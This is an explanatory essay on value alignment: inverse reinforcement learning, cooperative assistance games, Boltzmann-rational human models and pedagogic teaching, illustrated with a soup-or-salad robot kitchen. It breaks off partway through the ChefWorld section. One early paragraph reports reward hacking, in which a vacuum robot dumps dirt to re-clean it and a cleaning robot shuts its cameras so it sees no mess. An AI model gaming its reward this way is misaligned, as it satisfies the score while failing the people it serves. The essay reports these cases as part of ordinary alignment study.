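# Whether value alignment requires validated models of human cognition, and what such models offer robot design

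## How a robot can infer an objective from behaviour

Value alignment is the problem of building machines that pursue what their users want. In this literature, "robot" means any artificial agent. A robot helping someone cook, for example, has to find out which meal she has in mind. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argued in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that this requires combining multi-agent decision theory, the mathematics of decision-makers whose choices affect one another, with models of human thinking that psychologists have tested on people. Their argument builds on older work about how a machine can infer a person's goal from their behaviour.

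### Why designers do not simply write the objective down

Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a machine by trial and error, starts from a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. Training then searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. The rule is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but not for most household tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that spans economics and machine learning, repeats the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, a task for which nobody has a ready-made score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) made the same point about driving, where a driver balances several things at once and could hardly say how much weight each one gets.

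A designer who writes a rule anyway may well get it nearly right, and a nearly right rule can still produce bad behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite the textbook case of a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, repeatedly. In another stock example, described in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, so it closes its cameras. Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces it to two overlapping causes, a scoring rule that fails to capture what the designer wants and an environment with loopholes. Patching the loopholes would not help with the vacuum robot, because it does exactly what its rule rewards.

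One way round the problem is behaviour cloning, which skips rewards and trains a network to copy what people do. The argument for inferring a reward function instead is that it carries over to new situations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If someone moves the table, a recorded path from sink to cupboard is useless, but a score that penalises lost time and broken plates still applies. Google Maps has used the approach at scale, inferring travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips with a 360-million-parameter model and improving the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use.

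### States, actions, policies and beliefs

The simulated kitchen that Fisac and colleagues built illustrates the vocabulary. It holds spinach, tomatoes and bread for making salad or soup. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, but no spinach. The person and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here what has happened to each ingredient so far. An *action* is an available move, such as chopping the spinach or waiting. The *reward function* R gives a score to each combination of state and action. The user's objective is a reward function with unknown parameters θ. In the kitchen, θ is either "soup" or "salad"; for a driver, it might be a list of weights on speed, comfort and safety. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each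 action in each state.

An action can be worth taking for what it makes possible later, so the quantity that matters for a choice is its *value*, Q:

Q(s, a; θ) = R(s, a; θ) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

Here, s is the state, a is the action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this kitchen, only the finished dish earns a reward, so chopping tomatoes earns nothing by itself, but it has a high value under both recipes.

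A *belief* is a set of probabilities, one for each possible objective. If the user wants either soup or salad and the robot has no idea which, its belief is 0.5 for soup and 0.5 for salad.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that a person's behaviour serves. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty the field still faces. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because then no action is worse than another. As a rule of thumb, they proposed choosing the reward function that most sharply distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the alternatives.

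An IRL algorithm also has to assume how a person's objective leads to their actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption the "behavioural model", and others call it the human model. It specifies how likely each action is, given each possible objective. According to the paper, most IRL algorithms assume that the person acts optimally, or optimally with some noise.

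IRL also assumes that the robot is a passive observer and that the person is an expert acting in isolation, who ignores the robot's need to learn, as Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) note in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This assumption is harmless for the Google trips, since the travellers had no robot to teach, but it is less plausible for someone who is showing a robot what to do. In a study from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), twelve people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm, and the researchers used a standard IRL method to fit reward functions to those demonstrations. The arm had asked for the demonstrations, in one condition after acting out what it had learned so far, so the participants would have known that they were teaching it.

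Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee-making to illustrate two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). First, it expects people to act efficiently, so it cannot account for good teaching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do more than make it the quickest way. They would explain the steps, show where the spare beans are, and point out what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. Second, a robot that watches someone every morning will infer a desire for coffee, and if it simply adopts the inferred reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself.

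### A game with one shared objective

To address both faults, they proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which recasts the problem as a game between a user and a robot. The game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how joint actions change the state, a set Θ of possible objectives, a shared reward function R(s, user's action, robot's action; θ), a starting distribution over states and objectives, and a discount factor.

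The game begins with a state and an objective θ drawn at random from the starting distribution. Both players know that distribution, but only the user sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Versions differ on who moves first within a step. Because the reward is shared, the robot is rewarded when the user gets her coffee, not when it gets coffee for itself. The user has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the rules require neither, because both receive more reward when the robot knows the objective.

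Many later authors call such a game an assistance game. An earlier model, the hidden-goal problem of Alan Fern and colleagues, also involved a machine helping a person whose goal it could not see. That model treated the person as part of the environment, acting from habit, whereas in CIRL she is a player who can choose her actions with the robot in mind.

### Why the robot's belief is all it needs to remember

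Two players who reason about each other can fall into a regress, in which the robot estimates what the user wants, the user estimates the robot's estimate, and so on. In general, when team members each hold private information, known planning methods take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes, and both players observe everything else.

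Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a proof by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the user a complete rule, for instance to add spinach if she wants salad and to wait if she wants soup. The user applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator cannot see θ but learns something about it from the action she takes. The game then has a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, which makes it a well-studied kind of problem called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible objectives. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

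In a POMDP, the robot's belief can replace its full history. Suppose that two different mornings in the kitchen lead to the same food on the counter and the same 70 per cent belief that the objective is salad. Every course of action then has the same prospects on both mornings, so knowing how the robot got there cannot help it choose. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. The theorem extends this result to the game, where some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot can therefore discard the history and keep one probability per objective.

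After this reduction, however, the coordinator must choose among all possible rules for the user. The number of rules is the number of her actions raised to the power of the number of objectives, so five actions and ten recipes give almost ten million, before counting the robot's own options. Malik and colleagues removed this factor by calculating the user's best reply directly during planning. A more serious problem is that the coordinator in the proof programs both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is "clearly infeasible in reality", and the robot's half of the solution is optimal only if the user always picks the best action.

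It is simpler to fix the human model in advance. The user then becomes part of the environment, and the robot faces an ordinary, if large, POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) took this approach in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. But the robot's success then depends on the human model, because the robot has no other basis for interpreting the user's actions.

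### From an action to a belief

The usual human model comes from mathematical psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that a person's relative preference between two options should not depend on which other options are on the table. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how much follows from a slightly stronger version. Let the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depend only on the difference d between their values, through some function ψ. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third. So ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better actions are also more probable, only an exponential function will do, and the choice rule has to be

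P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / (sum of exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)) over all available actions a′)

The probability of an action given θ is proportional to exp(β times the action's value). This is the Boltzmann form of the Luce choice rule, and a person who follows it is called Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. When the rationality coefficient β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

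Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose the option that is best for them, but their rewards include private fluctuations that an observer cannot see. If those fluctuations follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. The "noise" in the formula therefore need not mean that anyone made a mistake. The rule has known weaknesses, especially with near-duplicate options, which *LESS is More* (2020) tries to fix.

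Given a human model, Bayes' rule does the rest. After seeing an action, the robot multiplies its old belief in each objective by the probability of that action under that objective, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

new belief in θ ∝ P(a | s, θ) × old belief in θ

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend the method from demonstrations to corrections, comparisons, spoken instructions and use of the off switch. A person who switches the robot off could have left it running, so her choice is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do. The designer has to specify the alternatives the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong list leads to wrong inferences.

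### Soup or salad

Suppose a robot thinks the user is equally likely to want soup or salad. The user can add spinach, which is right for salad, or wait, which is right for soup. The right action has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.

The user adds spinach. Suppose the robot's human model has β = 2. A user who wanted salad would add spinach with probability e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88, and a user who wanted soup would add it with probability 1 / (e² + 1), about 0.12. The prior is even, so the robot's belief that she wants salad rises from 0.5 to 0.88. With β = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the belief rises only to 0.62. The last column below assumes that she makes a second choice of the same kind.

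| β in the human model | Chance of spinach if she wants salad | Chance of spinach if she wants soup | Belief in salad after one spinach | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The user did the same thing in every row, but what the robot learned from it depended on the human model. That difference can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.8 that the user wants salad, and the user waits. With β = 2, the belief falls to 0.35, and the robot should start on the soup if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. With β = 0.5, the belief falls only to 0.71, and the robot should carry on with the salad.

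A wrong β also makes the robot's confidence wrong. If people choose with β = 0.5 but the robot assumes β = 2, then each time it starts from even odds and sees someone choose spinach, it will be 88 per cent sure that the goal is salad, but it will be right only 62 per cent of the time.

In a simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot did best when it assumed an intermediate β, even though a higher β can let the robot infer more from each action. A simulated user steered the robot across a grid to teach it which places were valuable, while the researchers varied how close to optimal the robot took her to be. With β at zero the robot learned nothing, and at very high settings many objectives predicted the same route, so the user could not show the robot which one was correct.

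*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works out an exact example with building blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for one target shape and one of two equally good moves for another. A perfectly rational user who ignores the robot makes that move with probability 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. If the robot initially considers the two shapes equally likely, seeing the move raises its belief in the first to two thirds, and raising β cannot increase it further. To exceed that limit, the robot needs a human model in which the user chooses her actions partly for what they reveal.

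Such a user has to judge what the robot has understood. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others. Fisac and colleagues expect people to apply it to robots as readily as to each other. A cook uses it when she sees the robot reach for the spinach and concludes that it thinks she is making salad.

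## The argument that alignment needs models of human cognition

The case that Fisac and colleagues make for bringing models of human thinking into value alignment has five premises:

1. Value alignment involves two agents, and one of them, the user, determines the objective.
2. The optimal solution of the game between them assumes that both are rational and that they coordinated before it began.
3. People do not meet that assumption.
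4. People do attribute minds to others, and they teach them.
5. A robot can use these abilities only if it has a model of them.

### What has to be true for the premises to hold

A cook and her robot are clearly two agents, and she decides what is for dinner. But the robot can learn her objective only if it exists before she acts and stays the same while she works. Having two agents also doesn't make game theory necessary, since AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, treats its user as part of the environment. Game theory is useful when the user changes her behaviour because of what the robot does or believes.

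Premise 2 concerns the proof in which an imaginary coordinator gives both players their policies. Fisac and colleagues show why rationality alone is not enough with an example in which the user can press a blue or a red button and the robot can fetch a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue works, but so does pressing blue for red, as long as both players expect it. If they expect different conventions, the robot fetches the wrong object every time, even if both are rational. People tend to settle on the obvious pairing, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, but in the mathematics of the game it is no better than the reverse. However, the premise is about optimal play, and a robot can be a good helper without playing optimally.

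Fisac and colleagues cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 work on errors of judgement to support the claim that people are not ideally rational. Few would dispute the claim, but it matters here only if the errors are large enough to change what the robot should do. The type of error matters too. Tversky and Kahneman described systematic errors, which push many people in the same direction. The human model that Fisac and colleagues use leaves these out, because its Boltzmann rule treats errors as random slips that become rarer as their consequences get worse.

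The evidence that people attribute minds to others is old and strong. Viewers of Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 film of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as characters with motives. In a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something then did what the adult had intended. On teaching, Fisac and colleagues rely on a 2014 study by Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths of how teachers choose examples for a learner who knows that they are teaching. Such teaching can help a kitchen robot only if people also teach robots, do so while working on a task with another purpose, and have a fair idea of what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that the user can compute this belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her misjudgements as noise in her choices.

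Premise 5 has the least support. Fisac and colleagues show that one way to use people's teaching is to build a robot that expects it. Justifying the words "only if" would also require showing that no other design would work. The argument does not rule out that a network trained on thousands of recordings of people teaching robots might learn what it means when a cook leaves the spinach alone, even if nobody had written down a theory of why cooks do that.

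### Four readings of "requires"

The claim that alignment requires a model of human cognition could mean any of these things:

- The designer must assume some link between behaviour and objective.
- That link must be realistic.
- Someone must have tested it on people.
- It must sit in the robot as an explicit theory, with separate variables for what the user wants and what she believes.

The need for some assumption linking people's objectives to their behaviour is close to a mathematical fact, because many objectives fit any given behaviour. In Bayes' rule, this assumption is the term P(a | s, θ), the probability that a person with objective θ takes action a in state s. It need not contain any psychology, since it could simply be that people always choose the best action for their objective.

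The argument for realistic models is that people depart from the ideal. As in the soup-or-salad example, a robot with the wrong β can be far too sure of its guess. But some tasks need less realism than others. If the robot starts from even odds and the two mistakes are equally bad, it will make salad after seeing the spinach whether it assumes β = 0.5 or β = 2.

An untested model of human cognition could be realistic by luck, but testing gives the designer evidence about whether it is. The argument supports testing indirectly, because a designer who stops assuming that people are perfectly rational has endless alternatives and needs some reason to pick one. But she could get that reason by trying out the finished robot with users, without testing a psychological theory separately.

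Only premise 5 bears on whether the theory must be explicit, and it would have to rule out robots that learn to interpret people without an explicit theory. Fisac and colleagues build an explicit model and show that it works in simulation, but this does not show that a robot without one would fail. Their argument therefore very strongly supports the need for some assumption about people, but gives little support to the need for an explicit theory.

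### Four grades of "empirically validated"

Fisac and colleagues describe their work as the first formal analysis of value alignment "grounded in empirically validated cognitive models". Models can be validated to different levels, and evidence that a model meets one level does not show that it meets the next.

| Grade of validation | How to test it in the kitchen | The 2017 model |
|---|---|---|
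| Support in laboratory tasks | Check whether people choose and teach this way in psychology experiments | Supported, for its ingredients |
| Fit to behaviour in the robot's own task | Compare predicted actions with those of real cooks | No test with people |
| Recovery of a known objective | Tell cooks which dish to make, then see whether the robot infers it | Simulated cooks only |
| Better results for people working with the robot | Compare meals made with and without the model | Simulated cooks only |

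The laboratory evidence supports the components of Fisac and colleagues' model, but not the finished model. In Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's account, teachers want the learner to understand. Fisac and colleagues changed that aim so that their cook wants dinner and teaches only as far as teaching helps her get it. They tested this altered model on simulated cooks whose behavior matched its assumptions exactly.

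A model can also predict behaviour well without helping the robot infer objectives. Soup and salad both need chopped tomatoes, so a model might correctly predict that nearly every cook chops tomatoes first, but the robot would learn nothing about which dish a cook is making by watching her do it. A model with the wrong β mispredicts how often people choose spinach, but the robot can still use it to infer the right dish. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether a model recovers objectives.

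### Letting the user say what she wants

Fisac and colleagues assume that the user "cannot or will not" name the recipe, which sets aside the obvious objection that she can just say "soup". In a kitchen with two recipes, the objection is right, because one word would tell the robot which recipe she wants. They offer a better answer in a plain-language account of the work. As requests grow from "hand me that object" to "help me make a sandwich", they leave more for the robot to work out. It has to know what kind of sandwich she wants, which part of the job to take on, and that it should keep the knife away from her face.

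Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system, CLIPS, for requests that leave things out. It assumes that the user makes a joint plan for herself and the robot, starts on her own part, and mentions some of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes such a plan, using Boltzmann-rational choices. It runs the plan forward, picks out the notable actions, such as handing over a key, and treats a few of them as a possible command. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words the robot has just heard. The belief update is the same as before, with an extra factor for the words:

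new belief in a goal and plan ∝ P(words | plan) × P(user's action | plan) × old belief

The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals it still considers possible. It has to ignore its own actions when it updates its beliefs about the user's goal. Otherwise, a robot that had been standing still might take its own inaction as evidence that the user's goal was one she could reach without help.

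Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 grid-world puzzles, where the user wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a simulated home. In one puzzle, the user asks for a red key when there are three, and her movements show which one she needs. In one household problem, she puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many. The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

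| Method | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Same model, words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Same model, actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images | 0.29 | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – |

No method could score 1, because some problems don't give enough information to identify the goal. In the gem puzzles, 97 per cent of the keys and doors that CLIPS chose were right, compared with 58 to 65 per cent for systems that took the request literally. Interpreting words therefore requires a human model as much as interpreting actions does, at least when people leave things out.

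However, the researchers wrote the problems to be ambiguous. They allowed only one instruction per gem puzzle because more would have made the goal trivial to infer, so the objection would largely hold in that small world if the user said more. The user was also simulated and followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. A hundred people judged what the simulated user wanted, and their answers correlated closely with those of CLIPS (0.93), but none of them worked with the robot. The study therefore shows that CLIPS can recover a known goal from scripted behaviour and that its interpretations of such behaviour are similar to people's.

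CLIPS contains an explicit theory of its user, but a later test in the same grid world suggests that a system can work without one. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave 20 problems to language models and to 52 students. With seven worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o identified the user's goal in 85 per cent of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 in 80 per cent, about the same as the students' 80.4 per cent. With only the two sample problems that the students had, the models scored 50 and 60 per cent. Nobody had programmed a Bayesian model of the user into them, but the longer prompt told them to apply theory of mind, and its examples showed them how to infer from the user's movements which gem she wanted. So guidance about people helped, even though it came as examples in plain English.

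Everyday requests can be much harder. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 400 text descriptions of household scenes, each ending in a request. When prompted to work out the person's goal first, GPT-5 picked the right object 81 per cent of the time if a literal reading was enough. If it had to infer the goal from what the person had been doing, it was right 18 per cent of the time, and only 7 to 8 per cent at the two hardest levels. Replacing the goal-first prompt with generated descriptions and pictures of each step made no significant difference. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each request and could not ask questions. It dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

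Asking users what they want can help a good deal. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a cooking robot that starts from a vague preference such as "something sweet and healthy", watches what the user does, and asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. Over 967 simulated sessions, asking about two questions per session raised the share of steps at which the robot had identified the right recipe from 57.5 per cent to between 75 and 79 per cent. The robot took three or four unnecessary steps per session, against 11 to 13 for systems that relied on language alone. The researchers also ran three sessions with a real robot and members of their own group. One participant asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending when it should still have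 been fetching ingredients. It also needed 12 to 14 seconds of processing at each step, which could cancel out the benefit of a correct inference.

The robot still needs a model of the human to choose its questions. "Pan or bowl?" is a good question only if someone making salad is likely to say "bowl" and someone making pasta is likely to say "pan". To judge this, the robot needs the probability of each answer given each objective, which is P(a | s, θ) where a is an answer instead of an action.

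A robot also has to know whose words it can trust. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had language models build block structures for two speakers who sometimes left out a colour or a number. The natural guess was always right for one speaker, but right in only 4 of 12 such cases for the other. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If asking ensures success, it yields a net 5 points, so guessing scores better on average only when the guess is right more than three times in four. The best policy is therefore to always ask the unreliable speaker about missing details and never ask the reliable one.

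None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1 per cent of the structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 asked often and reached 85.6 and 89.4 per cent, but they questioned both speakers about equally. In a related experiment, people who asked questions did so on 37.1 per cent of trials with the unreliable speaker and 27.5 per cent with the reliable one, even though they never got an answer. The models also distinguished between the speakers to some extent, since in a separate test all three were less confident about the unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions, though Claude only slightly.

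Telling the robot what to do is often the best way to convey an objective, especially when there are few possible ones. But the robot still needs assumptions about what people leave unsaid, how they answer questions, and how much each speaker's omissions can mislead it.

### The argument from trust

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a separate reason for building human cognition into machines. They argue that many people want to delegate to AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that can faithfully convey its reasoning. Some people, organisations or governments may trust only this kind of AI to act for them when the stakes are high. This does not imply that nobody can rely on a system that reasons differently, and they accept that human-like reasoning is not always best.

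Unlike Fisac and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues want the robot's own reasoning to resemble its user's reasoning at its best. A robot that understood its user perfectly could still plan her dinner by a method she finds alien. Copying all her choices would not be enough either, because she made some of them when tired and the robot could make the same choices for different reasons. Several systems that learn from people's choices assume that people add up weighted scores, but many of the decision-makers researchers interviewed used rules with cut-offs.

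Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States and excluded eight for unusually short or long completion times. They described three kinds of AI: one that cannot explain its decisions, one that explains them accurately but reasons in an unfamiliar way, and one that explains them accurately and reasons like "a thoughtful, informed person". Of the participants, 86.6 per cent said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-like kind if all three were equally accurate. This question was easy to say yes to, since any one scenario was enough. When participants chose between the three for 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority picked the human-like kind in only five, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned towards the kind with unfamiliar reasoning for software faults, investment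 risk and card fraud, and towards the kind that cannot explain its decisions for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

Clarity did not fully explain the preference for human-like reasoning. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, participants also ranked systems that differed in how easy they were to understand and modify. They ranked a human-like system that was easy to understand but that they could not modify above an unfamiliar one that was equally easy to understand and that they could modify.

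Even so, participants wanted more than a copy of themselves. They rated how much various qualities would increase their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating for correcting the user's own systematic errors was 0.76 points higher in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, while the rating for making the same decisions as the user was only 0.37 points higher. The survey also measured stated opinions about imaginary systems that participants had to assume were equally accurate, an assurance real users seldom have. It does not show whether real users would refuse to rely on a system with a better record because it reasoned differently.

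Keswani and colleagues cite a study of military medics which suggests that the likeness can be partial. Medics were willing to delegate triage (deciding which casualties to treat first) to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, as long as the difference stayed within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favored their own group.

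## A robot that expects its user to teach it

### Two paperclips or one of each

The best action for someone working alone can be a poor way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a simple game. The user first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the user and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot doesn't know θ and starts out treating every value as equally likely.

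A user with θ = 0.52 likes paperclips very slightly more than staples. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth 1, so on her own she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone then concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. It makes 90 paperclips, the best choice for the average of that range, 0.75. To this user they are worth only 46.8, for a total of about 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50 whatever θ is, which brings the total to 51, so she gains 3.2 on the robot's turn by giving up 0.04 on her own.

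The user should make one of each if θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ, and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is below 51/92. By symmetry, it is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92. A user who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot has no reason to change its behaviour in response, because it can now infer from two paperclips that θ is above about 0.55, and 90 paperclips is still the right reply.

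Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their grid simulation, where a user demonstrates a route before the robot acts alone. An expert route goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. A route chosen to teach also visits the second most valuable spot. Across 500 randomly drawn objectives, the teaching routes beat the expert ones on every measure the researchers used, including how much reward the robot later missed. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach, even if those demonstrations earn less reward.

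The robot in that simulation still took each route at face value. A *literal* user simply pursues her objective, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A *pedagogic* user also chooses actions for what they reveal about her objective, and a *pragmatic* robot assumes a pedagogic user. "Pragmatic" comes from the study of language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". A pragmatic robot likewise draws conclusions from what its user could have done but didn't.

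### Four linked calculations

Fisac and colleagues worked out how such a pair should behave. In their version of the game, the user sees the robot's move before choosing her own, since people can usually predict what a robot will do once it starts moving. Below, s is the state, b is the robot's belief, a_H is the user's action, and a_R is the robot's action.

The user follows the Boltzmann rule:

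P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The formula looks like the one for a literal user, but Q is now the value of the whole game, the best the team can expect from this point on. This value depends on what the robot believes, so an action that does nothing for the food can have a high value if it corrects one of the robot's mistaken beliefs.

The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule, using those probabilities:

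b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

The robot picks the action with the highest expected value. It doesn't know θ or what the user will do next, so it averages over both:

best a_R = the action that maximises the sum, over all θ and a_H, of b(θ) × P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)

The last equation links each step to the next. Equations of this kind, which define the value of acting now through the value of the situation that follows, are called Bellman equations:

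Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × (expected value of Q at the next state s′ and belief b′)

Here r is the immediate reward. At the next step, the robot again picks its best action and the user again follows the Boltzmann rule.

These equations are circular. To update its belief after the user chops spinach, the robot needs the probability that she would do that if she wanted soup, and the probability if she wanted salad. Those probabilities depend on how valuable chopping spinach would be in each case. That value depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on its updated belief. In an ordinary POMDP, the designer can specify in advance how likely each observation is in each hidden state. Here, those probabilities have to be computed together with the values of the user's actions.

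Fisac and colleagues do this by working backwards from the last step, where the value of an action is just its reward because there is no future for a belief to influence. At each earlier step, back to the first, they look for values and belief updates that are consistent with each other. Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point because applying the equations to it again doesn't change it.

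### How a fixed point ends the regress

A simpler model of pure teaching makes it easier to see why this stops the regress of "I think that you think". *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes a teacher and a learner who start from a shared convention about which examples fit which ideas. The learner interprets examples by considering how the teacher chooses them, and the teacher favours examples that the learner is likely to interpret correctly. Each rule is an equation, and one can solve the pair by applying them in turn until the answers stop changing.

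Suppose a cook can start by chopping tomatoes, which suit both soup and salad, or spinach, which suits only salad, and the robot considers the two dishes equally likely. A literal salad-maker is equally likely to chop either one first, so a robot that assumes a literal cook and sees tomatoes puts the chance of soup at 2/3. A salad-maker who knows this has a reason to prefer spinach, and by the equations she picks it three times in four. If the robot allows for that, seeing tomatoes raises its estimate of the chance of soup to 4/5. Further rounds give 6/7, then 8/9, and the sequence approaches 1. In the limit, tomatoes mean soup and spinach means salad. Once both players follow that rule, another round of reasoning about each other would not change it, so neither has to work through the whole sequence.

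### Choosing between fixed points

The equations can have several solutions. With the blue and red buttons, the obvious pairing and its reverse are both solutions. Another solution is useless because the robot ignores the buttons. The user then has no reason to prefer either button and presses at random, so the robot is right to ignore them.

Yang and colleagues measure what happens when a teacher and learner settle on different conventions, scoring the learner by the probability that it ends up with the idea the teacher meant. With two ideas and a consistent teacher, a learner with the same convention scores 1, one that learns nothing from the examples scores ½, and one with the reverse convention scores 0. So a robot that confidently interprets its user's examples by the wrong convention does worse than one that ignores them.

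In practice, no user and robot share identical assumptions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, proved for this kind of teaching model that small differences in the starting assumptions lead to small differences in the solution. But small disagreements grow as the user and robot get closer to always taking their best option, and if their starting assumptions favour different pairings, their plans can end up completely mismatched. A robot that expects near-perfect teaching is therefore more fragile than one that allows for noise.

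Lazarski and Fernández Fisac choose between solutions by starting from a literal user, who ignores the robot. Their robot models this user, then a literal robot that learns from her, and then a pedagogic user who anticipates that literal robot. It interprets the real user as the pedagogic one. In their block-building task, both target shapes can start with a block at the side, but only one can also start with a block on top. A pedagogic user who wants that shape will start on top, because a block at the side might be misread. A block at the side then means the other shape. The literal user acts as the focal point, since the convention builds on what each action is already useful for.

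That method doesn't help with the buttons, because someone who ignored the robot would have no reason to press either one. The pairing has to come from outside the game, for instance from the matching colours. Wang and colleagues also found in simulations that stopping after a single round of reasoning made communication more sensitive to disagreements than computing the full fixed point. But they used randomly generated tables of examples, and a robot's task may have more obvious pairings.

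### Soup or salad in ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in their simulated kitchen, ChefWorld. Spinach can be absent or chopped. Tomatoes can be absent, chopped or puréed, and bread can be absent, sliced or toasted, so the food has 18 possible states. Since both dishes need toast, the user cannot finish either one without the robot.

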